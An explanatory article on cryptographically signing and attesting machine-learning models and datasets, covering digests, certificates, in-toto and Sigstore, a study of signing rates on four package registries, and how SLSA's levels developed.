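# Signing and attesting machine-learning models and datasets in stages

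## Hashes, signatures and attestations, and what counts as a machine-learning artifact

Model signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to a machine-learning model so that anyone who receives the model can check who released it and whether its files have changed since. It adapts code signing, a routine step in software publishing. Signing is needed because one company may train a large model and put it on a public website, and other companies that may know nothing about the first then download it, adapt it and build it into products. Datasets are shared the same way. The term *ML artifact* covers both models and datasets, and means a file or set of files that people produce or use in machine learning.

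A valid signature shows who vouches for a model, but not that the model is safe, accurate or free of hidden behaviour. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that performance, fairness and robustness depend on the training process and the data, and that a producer still has to test for them. CoSAI is an industry group in which Google, NVIDIA, IBM and others write security guidance. The paper divides signing practice into three maturity levels, and the simplest requires only a signature over the model's files.

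### What a model release contains

Most of a model is its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, but running it requires several other files. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* records an ordinary upload of ten files to Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets. Three of the files hold the weights. An index maps the names of the weights to the files that hold them, as AMD's *Hugging Face format (safetensors format)* explains. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, and a tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. The chat template lays out a conversation in the format the model expects, and the README serves as the model card, a description for human readers.

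A model's small files matter as much as its large ones, because someone who edits the chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A check on the weight files alone would miss the edit. CoSAI recommends one signature over a manifest, a list of the artifact's files with a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of each. It advises against signing each file separately, which would require users to collect and verify several signatures and could let the files become inconsistent with each other. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, built its OMS format for models around a single signed manifest.

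Suppose a fictional company, Fenwick Labs, trains a base model, meaning a general-purpose model for others to adapt. The release has two weight files, `model-1.safetensors` and `model-2.safetensors`, and a tokenizer, `tokenizer.json`. (A real release would have other files too.) Fenwick uploads them to a hub. Calder, a fictional maker of customer-service software, downloads them and plans to fine-tune the model (train it further on Calder's own examples) and then quantize it (store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware).

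### What a digest proves

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any size, whether Fenwick's tokenizer or a weight file of many gigabytes, into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a paper on checking models as they load onto graphics processors, describe the classic construction. The function pads the input to a whole number of blocks, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. It starts from a fixed value *H*₀ and works through the blocks in order, each time feeding a compression function *h* with the current block and the previous output:

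*H*ᵢ = *h*(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

The last output, *H*ₙ, is the digest. Changing a single bit alters the output for its block and, through the chain, the outputs for later blocks.

With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen digest (preimage resistance) or two different inputs that share a digest (collision resistance). Calder relies on a property close to preimage resistance, which is that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same digest as Fenwick's. Collision resistance matters when the producer is under suspicion, because a producer who could find collisions might prepare a harmless and a harmful model with the same digest, show the harmless one to an auditor and ship the harmful one. The old function MD5 is not collision resistant, which is reason enough to avoid it.

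Calder can compute the digest of the downloaded file and compare it with Fenwick's. A match shows that the file has the same bytes as the one Fenwick hashed, but not who made it, so Calder needs to get Fenwick's digest through a trusted channel.

The standard cautionary case is Linux Mint, a free operating system. On 20 February 2016 attackers broke into its website through the WordPress software and pointed the download links for one edition at a copy with a back door. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that they also changed the checksum on the site (a digest, in this context) so that the altered copy would pass. A visitor could check the download against the checksum correctly and still install the back door. Anyone who can change the link can also change the checksum beside it, as *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* points out. A stronger hash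 function does not prevent this, and neither does an encrypted connection. Clement Lefebvre, the project's head, told readers in the comments under Linux Mint's own notice that HTTPS would have delivered the same false information.

Hundreds of people downloaded the bad copy that day. Lefebvre said the attack was discovered quickly because copies of the genuine digests existed in many other places and users noticed the contradiction. The project also had a better defence, a signed list of checksums, but according to *Backdoored Linux Mint* the download page neither mentioned the signature nor explained how to check it. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, notes that the intruders compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys. Without those keys, they could not have forged the signature.

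A malicious file can also have a valid digest. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined the project. The uploads had valid digests because a file always matches the digest computed from it, as Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* observes. Developers who had recorded the digest of an earlier release in a lock file were protected until their next update, but PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest.

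### What signatures and certificates add

A signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. Fenwick generates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file *m*, Fenwick computes the digest *H*(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Calder holds a file *m*′ that may or may not be the original. It computes *H*(*m*′) and runs a verification function on Fenwick's public key, *H*(*m*′) and *s*. The function accepts only if *s* was made from that digest with Fenwick's private key. An attacker who controls the hub can still replace both the file and the digest, but cannot make a signature that passes verification with Fenwick's public key.

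An attacker could still replace the public key itself. A commenter under Linux Mint's notice pointed out that an attacker who could change the download link could also change the link to the project's key. A certificate mostly solves this problem. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular identity. Web browsers already rely on certificates, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* draws the comparison with HTTPS, under which an authority binds a website's domain to its public key. With certificates, Calder needs to hold only the authority's key in advance, rather than a separate key for every company whose models it uses, but it has to trust the authority not to issue a certificate in Fenwick's name to somebody else. Keyless signing, in which the authority issues a short-lived certificate to a signer who has logged in,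 involves the same trade-off.

Calder still has to decide whom to trust. An attacker can obtain a valid certificate under another name and sign a tampered model with it, so checking only that somebody signed the model gives very little protection. The check must also include the name Calder expects. PyPI's documentation describes a user who trusts the first identity seen for a project and then meets a release from a look-alike account, or one with no attestation. Software can flag the change, but it cannot judge whether the original identity deserved trust. A valid signature also proves only that the signer had access to the identity at the time of signing, so if a thief takes over Fenwick's account, the thief's signatures will pass the same check as Fenwick's.

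### What an attestation adds

A bare signature doesn't specify what the signer is claiming. Fenwick might have signed the model because it trained it, because the model passed a test, or because a manager approved the release. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a graded specification for build records, treats such a signature as a single bit of information. The signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what the bit means, and they need new keys for each additional meaning. An attestation is a signed statement by a named identity that something is true of an artifact with a given digest. Because the statement includes the claim, Fenwick can use one key for any number of different claims.

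CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim about models. An integrity claim ties a model to its digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim can cover anything else, such as a benchmark score. The consumer decides whether to trust the claimant and then validates the signature, but a valid signature doesn't make the claim true. CoSAI's remedy is for a consumer who catches a false claim to trust that claimant less in future. This works only after the fact, and only for claims that somebody can test. Calder could rerun a benchmark in an afternoon but would struggle to find out that Fenwick had left a dataset off its list.

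A missing attestation can also warn users. PyPI notes that attestations let users detect a release that did not come through a project's usual workflow. LiteLLM users would have needed a history of attested releases for comparison, but the project adopted Trusted Publishers, the PyPI upload method that supports attestations, only after the attack.

The usual format has several layers, one inside another. If Fenwick attested to a test result, the document would look roughly like this, with invented and shortened digests:

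```
envelope (DSSE)
  payloadType:  in-toto statement, as JSON
  payload:
    subject:
      model-1.safetensors    sha256: 4be1...
      model-2.safetensors    sha256: c07a...
      tokenizer.json         sha256: 91d3...
    predicateType:  test result, version 1
    predicate:      benchmark: support-questions; score: 71
  signatures:   one, made with Fenwick's private key
```

The payload is a statement in the format defined by in-toto, an open-source project for verifiable records of how people produce software. Its *subject* lists the artifacts the claim is about. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by digest, and the file name is optional. The statement still applies if Calder renames the files or fetches them from a mirror, but it no longer covers a file if one byte of that file changes. A subject may carry digests from several hash functions,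 and a match on any one is enough, so a consumer that still accepted MD5 would get only MD5's protection. The producer and consumer therefore have to agree on which functions to accept.

The *predicate* holds the claim, and the *predicate type* identifies the claim's format so that a program can parse it. In-toto's maintainers vet a set of predicate types for common uses and accept proposals for new ones.

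Around the statement goes the envelope. DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, has fields for the payload, the payload's type and the signatures. The signer does not sign the payload alone. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, documentation from a widely used set of open-source signing tools, the signature covers a string made up of these parts, with a space between each:

"DSSEv1", length of type, type, length of payload, payload

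Because the signature covers the type, an attacker cannot take a document that Fenwick signed as one type and pass it off as another. The lengths determine where the type ends and the payload begins. The manifest and its signature are also in one file, a practical benefit that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions. Sigstore then adds an outer bundle with the certificate or public key that a verifier needs.

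### Where tampering can occur between training and use

Three roles recur in a model's supply chain. The producer creates and signs the model. A distributor, such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, stores it and passes it on. The consumer runs it or builds on it. Calder is a consumer when it downloads Fenwick's model and becomes a producer when it releases a fine-tuned version, because its customers then rely on what Calder signs.

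When Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library in April 2025, it described a model's typical route in three stages: one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into an application. Different companies may handle each stage, and the model may pass through hubs in between. An attacker might alter the weights slightly, add a back door that responds only to certain inputs, or hide code in the saved file. The table follows Fenwick's model along this route, assuming that Fenwick signs as soon as training ends and that Calder checks for Fenwick's name immediately before loading the model.

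| Point of tampering | Example | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | An outsider poisons a dataset that Fenwick downloads | No |
| Between training and upload | An insider at Fenwick swaps a weight file | Yes |
| On the hub | An intruder replaces the tokenizer | Yes |
| In transit | An attacker on the network alters the download | Yes |
| On Calder's storage | An insider at Calder edits a weight file | Yes |

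The first row is the serious gap. A signature protects only against changes made after signing, and Google's own account of the protection assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and research showing that an attacker can buy the expired web domains that host parts of public datasets and change the data. Fenwick can narrow the gap by checking signatures on its own inputs. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) lists these as datasets, model source code, machine-learning frameworks and sometimes an earlier model.

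The result in the second row depends on when Fenwick signs. If it had signed at upload, the insider's replacement would have carried a valid signature. This is why CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible, though it also sees value in a second attestation at publication. Maruseac and colleagues note that without a signature, nothing on a public hub indicates that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

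Hubs control who may write to a repository. Hugging Face requires a token for every upload, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*, but anyone with the right token can replace or delete files, and tokens leak, as LiteLLM's maintainers discovered. Model signing protects against a distributor altering a model only for consumers who verify the signature and who learned the producer's identity from somewhere other than the hub, so CoSAI overstates when it says that signing completely eliminates this risk. A dishonest hub could also serve an old, flawed version of Fenwick's model whose signature is still valid.

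The last two rows show why timing matters for the consumer too. Encryption protects a download only in transit, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a check at download can't detect later changes on Calder's own disks. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying as close to use as possible, ideally just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. It also expects consumers to apply their own rules in addition to checking the signature, and gives the example of banning models in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it. Calder could refuse such a file even if it had Fenwick's valid signature.

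## What package registries learned about optional and mandatory signing, 2005 to 2023

Programmers signed software packages long before anyone signed models. A package is a unit of reusable software. Its maintainers usually publish it through a registry such as PyPI, a public site where other people's tools download it automatically. Each registry's operators must decide whether to require signatures, accept them or do without, and between 2005 and 2023 the operators of four large registries made different choices. The four include Hugging Face, so the comparison covers models as well as ordinary software.

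Most of the signatures used PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a signing and encryption system from 1991. GPG is a free program that implements it. PGP does not depend on a certificate authority. A maintainer generates a key pair and uploads the public key to a keyserver, a public directory where anyone checking a signature can find it. The maintainer then has to guard the private key for years, renew it before it expires, and revoke it if it is stolen.

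### Four registries and their rules

Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has the oldest mandate. According to *PGP vs. sigstore* by Sonatype, which manages the registry, the Apache Software Foundation made PGP signatures compulsory for its own releases in 2002. The Apache Maven project applied the same policy to Maven Central in 2005. Enforcement seems to have lagged. Sonatype's *How to Generate PGP Signatures With Maven* (2010) told maintainers that they had to provide signatures, but that October a commenter on *Add PGP signature support to the maven plugin* (2010), a feature request for the Java build tool Gradle, reported that unsigned packages still seemed to get through. Sonatype now requires a separate signature for every file in a release, an arrangement CoSAI advises against for models. The maintainer must also send the public key to a keyserver, as Sonatype's *GPG* explains.

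PyPI accepted PGP signatures but didn't require them, and its administrators gradually lost interest in them. The rewritten site that replaced the old one in 2018 no longer showed signatures on its web pages. In *GPG signatures invisible in new PyPI*, Harihareswara (2018) told a Debian developer who relied on the signatures that programs could still find them through PyPI's API. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023.

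Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with the other software it needs to run. In 2015, Docker added signing to its command-line program under the name Docker Content Trust. A publisher signs a tag, the label that identifies one version of an image, and a companion service called Notary stores and manages the cryptographic material. The feature was optional for both publishers and users. According to Docker, a download contacted Notary only if the user had turned on signature checking.

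Hugging Face let users sign commits, the recorded changes that make up a repository's history, and had no stated policy on whether they should.

### How the quasi-experiment compared them

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) used these differences to study what makes maintainers sign. They looked for popular registries where maintainers do the signing and where the rules on signing differed or had changed over time. JavaScript's npm signs packages itself, which is less work for maintainers but leaves users unable to detect changes made while the registry is handling the package.

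The researchers could not assign maintainers to registries at random, so they ran a quasi-experiment, treating each registry's rules as an intervention on its maintainers and comparing the results. This works only if the registries have no other differences that affect signing. To support that assumption, they cite research that found similar security practices on PyPI and npm, and other work suggesting that people reuse models in much the same way as packages. They are less confident about Hugging Face, where many uploads come from researchers with little incentive to follow secure engineering practice, but say that none of their main results depends on it.

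The assumption matters most for Maven Central, which has required signatures since 2005. The study's data begin in 2015, so the study cannot compare signing before and after the mandate. The case that the mandate raised signing therefore depends on comparing Maven Central with other registries.

The researchers gathered packages published from January 2015 to December 2023 and kept those with at least five versions so they could study change over time. They counted tags as versions on Docker Hub and commits as versions on Hugging Face. The filter removed more than nine in ten Docker Hub repositories and about three-quarters of Hugging Face models, so the results describe projects with some history, not one-off uploads. On Maven, they used a random sample because they had to download every file along with its signature.

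| Registry | Packages found | Packages measured | Unit that carries a signature | Test of a good signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 499,588 | 49,959 | File | GPG verifies it with a key from a keyserver |
| PyPI | 623,346 | 205,513 | File | GPG verifies it with a key from a keyserver |
| Docker Hub | 1,001,771 | 91,719 | Image tag | A signature exists |
| Hugging Face | 559,517 | 128,338 | Commit | The website labels it "verified" |

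In the study, *quantity* is the share of these units that have a signature, and *quality* is the share of signatures that are good. To check PGP signatures, the researchers tested eight keyservers using about 3,800 keys, then searched for every key on the four that responded reliably. The test for Docker Hub is much weaker. Docker's tool will not upload a faulty signature, so the researchers counted every signature they found as valid.

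The team calculated the share of new units that had a signature on each day. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same average, showed that the registries' rates differed (*F* = 116,136, with a *p*-value that rounds to zero). Pairwise Tukey tests then found differences between every pair except PyPI and Hugging Face, whose rates were both near zero. The team also listed events that might have encouraged or discouraged signing, including policy changes, attacks and new government standards. After looking for visible shifts in a separate sample, they selected four events and used *t*-tests to compare signing before and after each one, assuming that any effect would appear within six months. They required *p* < 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. They excluded Hugging Face because it had too few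 signatures.

### Signing rates and failures in 2023

The registries differed widely in the last full year of data. The right-hand column gives the share of everything published that had a good signature, calculated by multiplying quantity by quality.

| Registry | Published in 2023 | With a signature | Good, among signatures | Good, among everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 1.55 million files | 97.1% | 72.9% | about 71% |
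| Docker Hub | 5 million tags | 1.0% | 100% (by design) | 1.0% |
| PyPI | 2.75 million files | 0.2% | 48.4% | about 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | 2.02 million commits | 0.06% (1,240) | 23.9% (296) | about 0.015% |

PyPI's figure includes the seven months after it stopped accepting signatures. Maven falls short of 100 per cent because it doesn't require signatures for packages it imports from other Java registries.

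More than 99 per cent of the failures on Maven and PyPI involved the public key rather than the signature. On Maven the most common problem was an expired key, which affected 15.0 per cent of signatures. New GPG keys expire after two years by default. Owners can extend them but must then send the updated key to the keyserver again, and evidently many forget. Another 7.3 per cent of Maven signatures had a missing key, which none of the four keyservers held. An outsider can't tell whether the maintainer published the key elsewhere or never published it. Missing keys were the main problem on PyPI, at 23.4 per cent, followed by revoked keys at 18.5 per cent. An owner may revoke a key because someone stole it or because it is due for replacement.

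Schorlemmer and colleagues counted expired keys strictly, including any key that had expired by the time they took their measurements, even if it was valid when the maintainer signed. Ignoring expiry would raise Maven's share of good signatures to about 88 per cent. That would be too generous, because 16.8 per cent of the Maven files whose keys eventually expired were signed after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid. Users could upgrade to a newer version with an unexpired signature in only 26.7 per cent of cases, and in only 8.0 per cent on PyPI.

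Maven's mandate got maintainers to sign their packages, but it did not get them to keep their keys valid and easy to find. Docker's tool prevented faulty signatures, but almost nobody used it. Users could check 71 per cent of everything published under Maven's mandate, compared with 1 per cent for Docker.

A signature protects only the users who check it. Apache advises people who download from Maven Central to verify signatures. In October 2022, Hervé Boutemy, who works with the team that manages the registry, informally polled a conference audience of mostly Java developers. All of them downloaded from Maven Central, but few checked signatures. The poll suggests that requiring publishers to sign packages does little to get users to verify them.

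### What changed signing rates, and what did not

Signing on PyPI fell after the site removed signatures from its pages in March 2018, and the change was significant in a *t*-test. This supports the view that registry policy matters, but the evidence is weaker because signing on PyPI was already in long-term decline. Docker Hub also showed a significant change in the months after PyPI's decision (*p* = 0.005), although nothing about PyPI's web pages should affect people who publish container images. The researchers note that this effect was small and had no clear long-term trend, but it still shows that ordinary drift can produce a significant result around an unrelated event.

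Clearer evidence comes from September 2019, when Docker Hub changed its website to make tags and security scans more visible. Signing there rose noticeably from the start of 2020. This was the largest effect in the study, and neither Maven nor PyPI showed any change. The update did not require signing, so any influence it had must have been indirect. Maintainers may have been more willing to sign tags that people could see.

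Attacks had little influence on signing. In April 2019 intruders broke into Docker Hub, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. Signing there hardly changed until the rise that followed the website change. In December 2020 news broke that intruders had used SolarWinds' software to reach its customers. The attack was one of the largest supply-chain attacks in history and led to a US executive order, but the study found no significant effect on signing in any registry. For Maven and Docker Hub the *p*-value was 0.021, below the common threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter one the team had set. The data do not rule out a small response, but they show no change close to the size of the gap between a registry that mandates signing and one that does not.

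The study also found that on three registries, a file was much more likely to be signed if an earlier file from the same package had been. The chance rose from 1.25 to 42.6 per cent on PyPI, from 2.47 to 88.3 per cent on Docker Hub, and from 0.07 to 15.1 per cent on Hugging Face. Maven's rate barely changed, because nearly everyone there signs anyway. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the first signature is the hardest because a maintainer has to learn the tool and set up a key only once, and each later signature takes little effort. Their explanation is plausible, but the rates would look similar if some maintainers cared more about security and signed everything from the start. The comparison therefore can't show that persuading a reluctant maintainer to sign once would create a lasting habit.

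### Why PyPI removed PGP

Donald Stufft, one of PyPI's administrators, had wanted to drop PGP signatures for years. In *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, Stufft (2016) argued that a PGP key can show who signed a package but not whether that person was allowed to. For example, a valid signature from Stufft on *requests*, a Python library, should count for no more than a forged one, because Stufft had no authority to release it. PyPI let maintainers list a key on their profiles, but signatures were meant to let users download a package without trusting PyPI, and users who rely on PyPI to identify the right key are still trusting it.

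PyPI's implementation also had faults. Profiles identified keys by a short ID, and an attacker could fairly easily generate another key with the same ID. PyPI never checked signatures on upload, so an invalid one could stay on the site indefinitely, and hardly anyone would have noticed because pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, ignored signatures. Stufft knew of one tool that did verify them, Debian's uscan, but said that Debian's packagers often responded to an error by turning off the check or accepting any new key they found. At the time, 27,931 of the 591,919 files on PyPI had a signature, a little under 5 per cent.

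PyPI removed support for PGP signatures in May 2023, after an audit of their use. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) reported that 1,069 different keys had produced about 50,000 signatures over the previous three years. About 30 per cent of the keys were not on any major public keyserver, and nearly half of the rest failed for other reasons, such as having expired or lacking a valid link to an identity. Only 36 per cent of the keys could support what Stufft called meaningful verification, which requires a valid signature, an unexpired key and enough information about the owner to judge whether it is the right key. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, users could have verified only 0.3 per cent of the files uploaded in that period. Stufft weighed this small benefit against a modest but continuing maintenance burden, since every new feature that dealt with stored files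 also had to handle signatures.

The audit's 36 per cent is consistent with the 48.4 per cent that Schorlemmer and colleagues found for 2023, because the audit counted keys, and one key may make thousands of signatures.

William Woodruff, the engineer behind the audit, had made a related case to Python developers that spring. In his talk *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem*, Woodruff (2023) objected that PGP leaves users to work out whose key may sign which package. He argued that people care about identities, have little interest in keys, and have never been good at looking after long-term secrets. He recommended keyless signing with Sigstore instead.

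In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion among Python developers, one contributor objected to the removal, arguing that the share of packages with signatures was irrelevant. Users who had confirmed a few maintainers' keys could check those maintainers' packages, the contributor said, and PyPI had taken that away because other people used PGP badly. Another contributor replied that these users could just as well get the signatures from the project's own site. The OpenStack project already published its signatures separately, because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would end support.

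Those hints weaken part of PyPI's argument. If the administrators discouraged signing and then removed it because few people signed, low use is weak evidence of how many would have signed with encouragement. The audit's finding on keys is harder to attribute to the discouragement, because it concerns the maintainers who signed anyway.

### What a commit signature does not cover

Hugging Face offered signing for a narrower purpose, to prevent impersonation. Git, the version-control software that underlies its repositories, controls who may upload a commit but lets that person put any name on it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that anyone can record a change as the work of Elon Musk, and the site may then link it to Musk's profile. To prevent this, a user signs commits with GPG and adds the public key to a Hugging Face account. The site marks a commit "verified" if the signature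 matches. Of the 1,240 signed commits in 2023, 944 did not get that label. Some of the signers may never have added a key, but the researchers could not find out.

A verified commit still gives little assurance about a whole model. Schorlemmer and colleagues observe that the signature covers a change, and that a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes. Suppose Fenwick signs the commit that adds its two weight files, and somebody with access to the repository later replaces `tokenizer.json` in an unsigned commit. The latest version that Calder downloads would then contain two files from a signed commit and one from an unsigned commit. The signatures are also stored in the repository's history, so if Calder copies the files to a server without that history, the server has no signatures to check.

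Calder could not easily check the signatures itself anyway. GitHub publishes its users' public keys, but Hugging Face did not, as a staff member confirmed in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on its forum. Schorlemmer's team asked the company for access to the keys, and it declined. Outsiders had to trust the site's label, so the signature offered no protection if the hub was compromised.

### Combining a mandate with a tool

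Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend that registries require signatures and supply a tool that creates them correctly. They predict that doing both would make signatures common and valid. None of the four registries had done both, so the prediction combines separate results from Maven and Docker. It does not cover whether users would check the signatures.

PyPI has since adopted half of the recommendation. It made attestations optional when it introduced them in November 2024, but it accepts only those that verify at upload. PyPI (2024) attributes this rule to its experience with PGP. Maven Central still requires PGP signatures. It now also checks Sigstore signatures when a maintainer supplies them, according to Socket's *Maven Central Adds Sigstore Signature Validation*.

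By July 2025 fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloads from Docker Hub used Docker Content Trust, and nobody was maintaining the open-source code behind Notary. Docker (2025) announced that certificates for its own official images would start to expire on 8 August of that year. Docker's software could not refresh a certificate it had already stored, so downloads would begin to fail, but only for users who had turned checking on. The company's workaround was to turn checking off. Docker will shut down the Notary service on 8 December 2026, and Microsoft plans to end support for Content Trust in its own registry in March 2028. Docker cannot create replacement signatures for publishers, so those who signed with Content Trust must sign again with another tool.

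## Signing without long-lived keys and grading build records, 2019 to 2023

On the package registries, most signature failures happened because a maintainer's key had expired or gone missing. Even a valid signature didn't show how the maintainer had made the file. Between 2019 and 2023, three open-source projects worked on these problems for ordinary software, and model signing later borrowed from all three. In-toto gives users a signed record of each step in making a program, Sigstore lets people sign without keeping a key, and SLSA grades how far users can rely on the record of a build.

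### A signed record for every step

Software usually goes through several steps before release. Developers write the source code, a build server compiles it into a program, and other systems test and package the result. The *in-toto* paper (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) observed that projects protected each step separately. An attacker could change a file between steps, and users could not tell whether somebody had skipped a step such as testing. For example, every package in Linux Mint's altered disk image had a signature, but nothing stopped users from installing the image.

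Under in-toto, the project's owner writes and signs a *layout*. This file lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files each step may use and produce. The person or automated system that carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files, with a digest of each. Users receive the layout and the records along with the software.

In the paper's example, Diana owns a project with three steps. The tagging step produces a source file, `foo.c`, and a translation file, `foo.po`. Bob compiles `foo.c` into a program, `foo`, and the final step packages `foo` with `foo.po`. The table compares Diana's rules for the compiling step with the record that Bob signs.

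| | Diana's layout | Bob's record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | `foo.c`, unchanged since the tagging step | `foo.c`, digest `bff95e...` |
| Command | `gcc foo.c -o foo` | `gcc foo.c -o foo` |
| Output | A new file called `foo` | `foo`, digest `25c696...` |
| Signer | Bob's key; one record is enough | Bob's signature |

The user's software verifies Diana's signature on the layout and checks that the layout has not expired. For each step, it discards records without a valid signature from an authorised key and stops if too few remain. Diana can require two or more parties to perform the same step and report the same result. The software then compares digests between steps, so the `foo.c` in Bob's record must match the one from the tagging step. Finally, it runs any inspections Diana has specified, such as looking for unexpected files in a zip archive, and applies the rules again in case an inspection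 created new files.

An attacker who breaks into a server but has no signing keys cannot swap a file between steps or skip a step without failing these checks. An attacker who steals Bob's key could sign a record for a malicious `foo`, but could not change `foo.po`, which has to match the tagging step. Diana can revoke the stolen key by publishing a new layout without it. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that three deployments of in-toto could have dealt with between 83 and 100 per cent of past supply-chain attacks.

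The records do not prove that an authorised signer's work was sound. A hacked compiler on Bob's machine would produce a bad `foo` and a valid record of it, and in-toto would reveal the problem only if Diana had required a second party to repeat the step. In-toto also relies on keys, and Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that users already know Diana's public key and that nobody has stolen the matching private key. They leave distributing the public key to other systems, and PGP had done that badly.

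### Signing with a login instead of a lasting key

Sigstore's designers wanted to make signing easy enough for ordinary developers to adopt. According to *Sigstore*, the paper that set out the system, they did this by tying signatures to accounts that developers already had and by using each key only briefly. The public service became generally available in October 2022, as OpenSSF (2022) announced. If Fenwick used it to sign its base model, the process would run as follows:

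1. Fenwick's release engineer logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for an account, and receives a token. An automated system can use an identity of its own.
2. Sigstore's software on the engineer's computer generates a new key pair. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the engineer's identity. It also publishes the certificate in a public log.
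4. The software signs the model with the private key, which it then discards.
5. The software sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which records the time.

Calder's software later makes the four checks listed in Sigstore's documentation. The software verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, compares the identity in the certificate with the one Calder expects, confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, and verifies a proof that Rekor's log includes the signing event. The certificate will probably have expired by then, but the log's timestamp shows that Fenwick signed while it was valid. Calder needs only Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key in advance. Sigstore distributes both through The Update Framework, a system for delivering software updates securely.

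The proof of inclusion relies on a tree of hashes. Rekor hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, which it signs. To prove that Fenwick's entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and Calder's software uses these hashes to recompute the final value. For a log with *n* entries, the proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. *Sigstore* reported 2.2 million signatures, and a proof for a log with that many entries would need at most 22 hashes.

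This design removes the main causes of failure on Maven Central and PyPI. Fenwick has no key to renew, and Calder doesn't have to search a keyserver because the certificate comes with the signature. A thief who breaks into the engineer's laptop a month later won't find a signing key. Fulcio's designers also tried to avoid having to revoke certificates, according to Sigstore's *Security Model*, a file in Fulcio's source code.

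In exchange, Fenwick and Calder have to trust other parties. Fulcio accepts a valid token as proof of identity, so anyone who takes over the engineer's account, or the identity provider itself, can get a certificate in Fenwick's name. A compromised Fulcio could issue one without any login. To make such certificates visible, Sigstore requires Fulcio to log every certificate and client software to reject any that are not in the log. Fenwick can then find certificates that it never requested.

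This works only if somebody watches the logs. Sigstore's *Threat Model* assumes that several monitors check them and compare results, and *Security model*, in Sigstore's online documentation, makes monitoring a condition of long-term trust. Even with close monitoring, Fenwick would discover a forged signature only after the attacker had made it, and Calder might have loaded the model by then. Rekor's operator could also fake timestamps over short periods, though Rekor's signed timestamps would preserve evidence of the change.

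Signers also depend on the service being available. The project's sponsors, which include Google, Red Hat and GitHub, committed to 99.5 per cent uptime, according to DevOps.com's *Sigstore Code Signing Service Becomes Generally Available*. That allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year.

### Why SLSA dropped its fourth level

SLSA covers the provenance of a program, which a Sigstore signature leaves out. Version 0.1 appeared in June 2021 with four levels. Level 1 required an automated build and a record of it, signed or unsigned. Level 2 added version control and a hosted build service that authenticated the record. Level 3 required the service to isolate builds from each other, and required the producer to keep a reliable history of source code changes. Level 4 required two people to agree on every change and a *hermetic* build, one that declares all its inputs beforehand and runs without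 network access.

The upper levels were much more demanding. SLSA's *Requirements* listed 2 requirements for level 1, 6 for level 2, 12 for level 3 and 20 for level 4, one of which producers could skip if they gave a reason. Level 4 was also unfinished, since it required platforms to meet "some TBD baseline security standard". SLSA's *Security levels* called level 4 the "ideal end state" and warned that reaching it could take years.

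In *1.0 proposal and next steps*, a message to the group writing the specification, Lock (2022) suggested leaving level 4 out of version 1.0 so that the group could signal with more confidence that the specification was ready for adoption. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, kept roughly the build and provenance requirements of levels 1 to 3. It postponed level 4, along with the rules on source code and on the general security of platforms. SLSA's summary of the changes describes version 1.0 as more stable than version 0.1 "but less ambitious".

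The same summary gives two main reasons. The maintainers thought they would probably have to change the postponed requirements in ways that broke existing tools, and they preferred to release a small, stable base rather than wait. They had also found the old levels cumbersome to adopt because each one combined unrelated requirements. For instance, a company with a well-isolated build platform would have stayed at level 2, with no credit for the platform, if the people changing its code did not use two-step verification. Version 1.0 therefore divided the specification into tracks, each with its own levels, and began with a track for builds.

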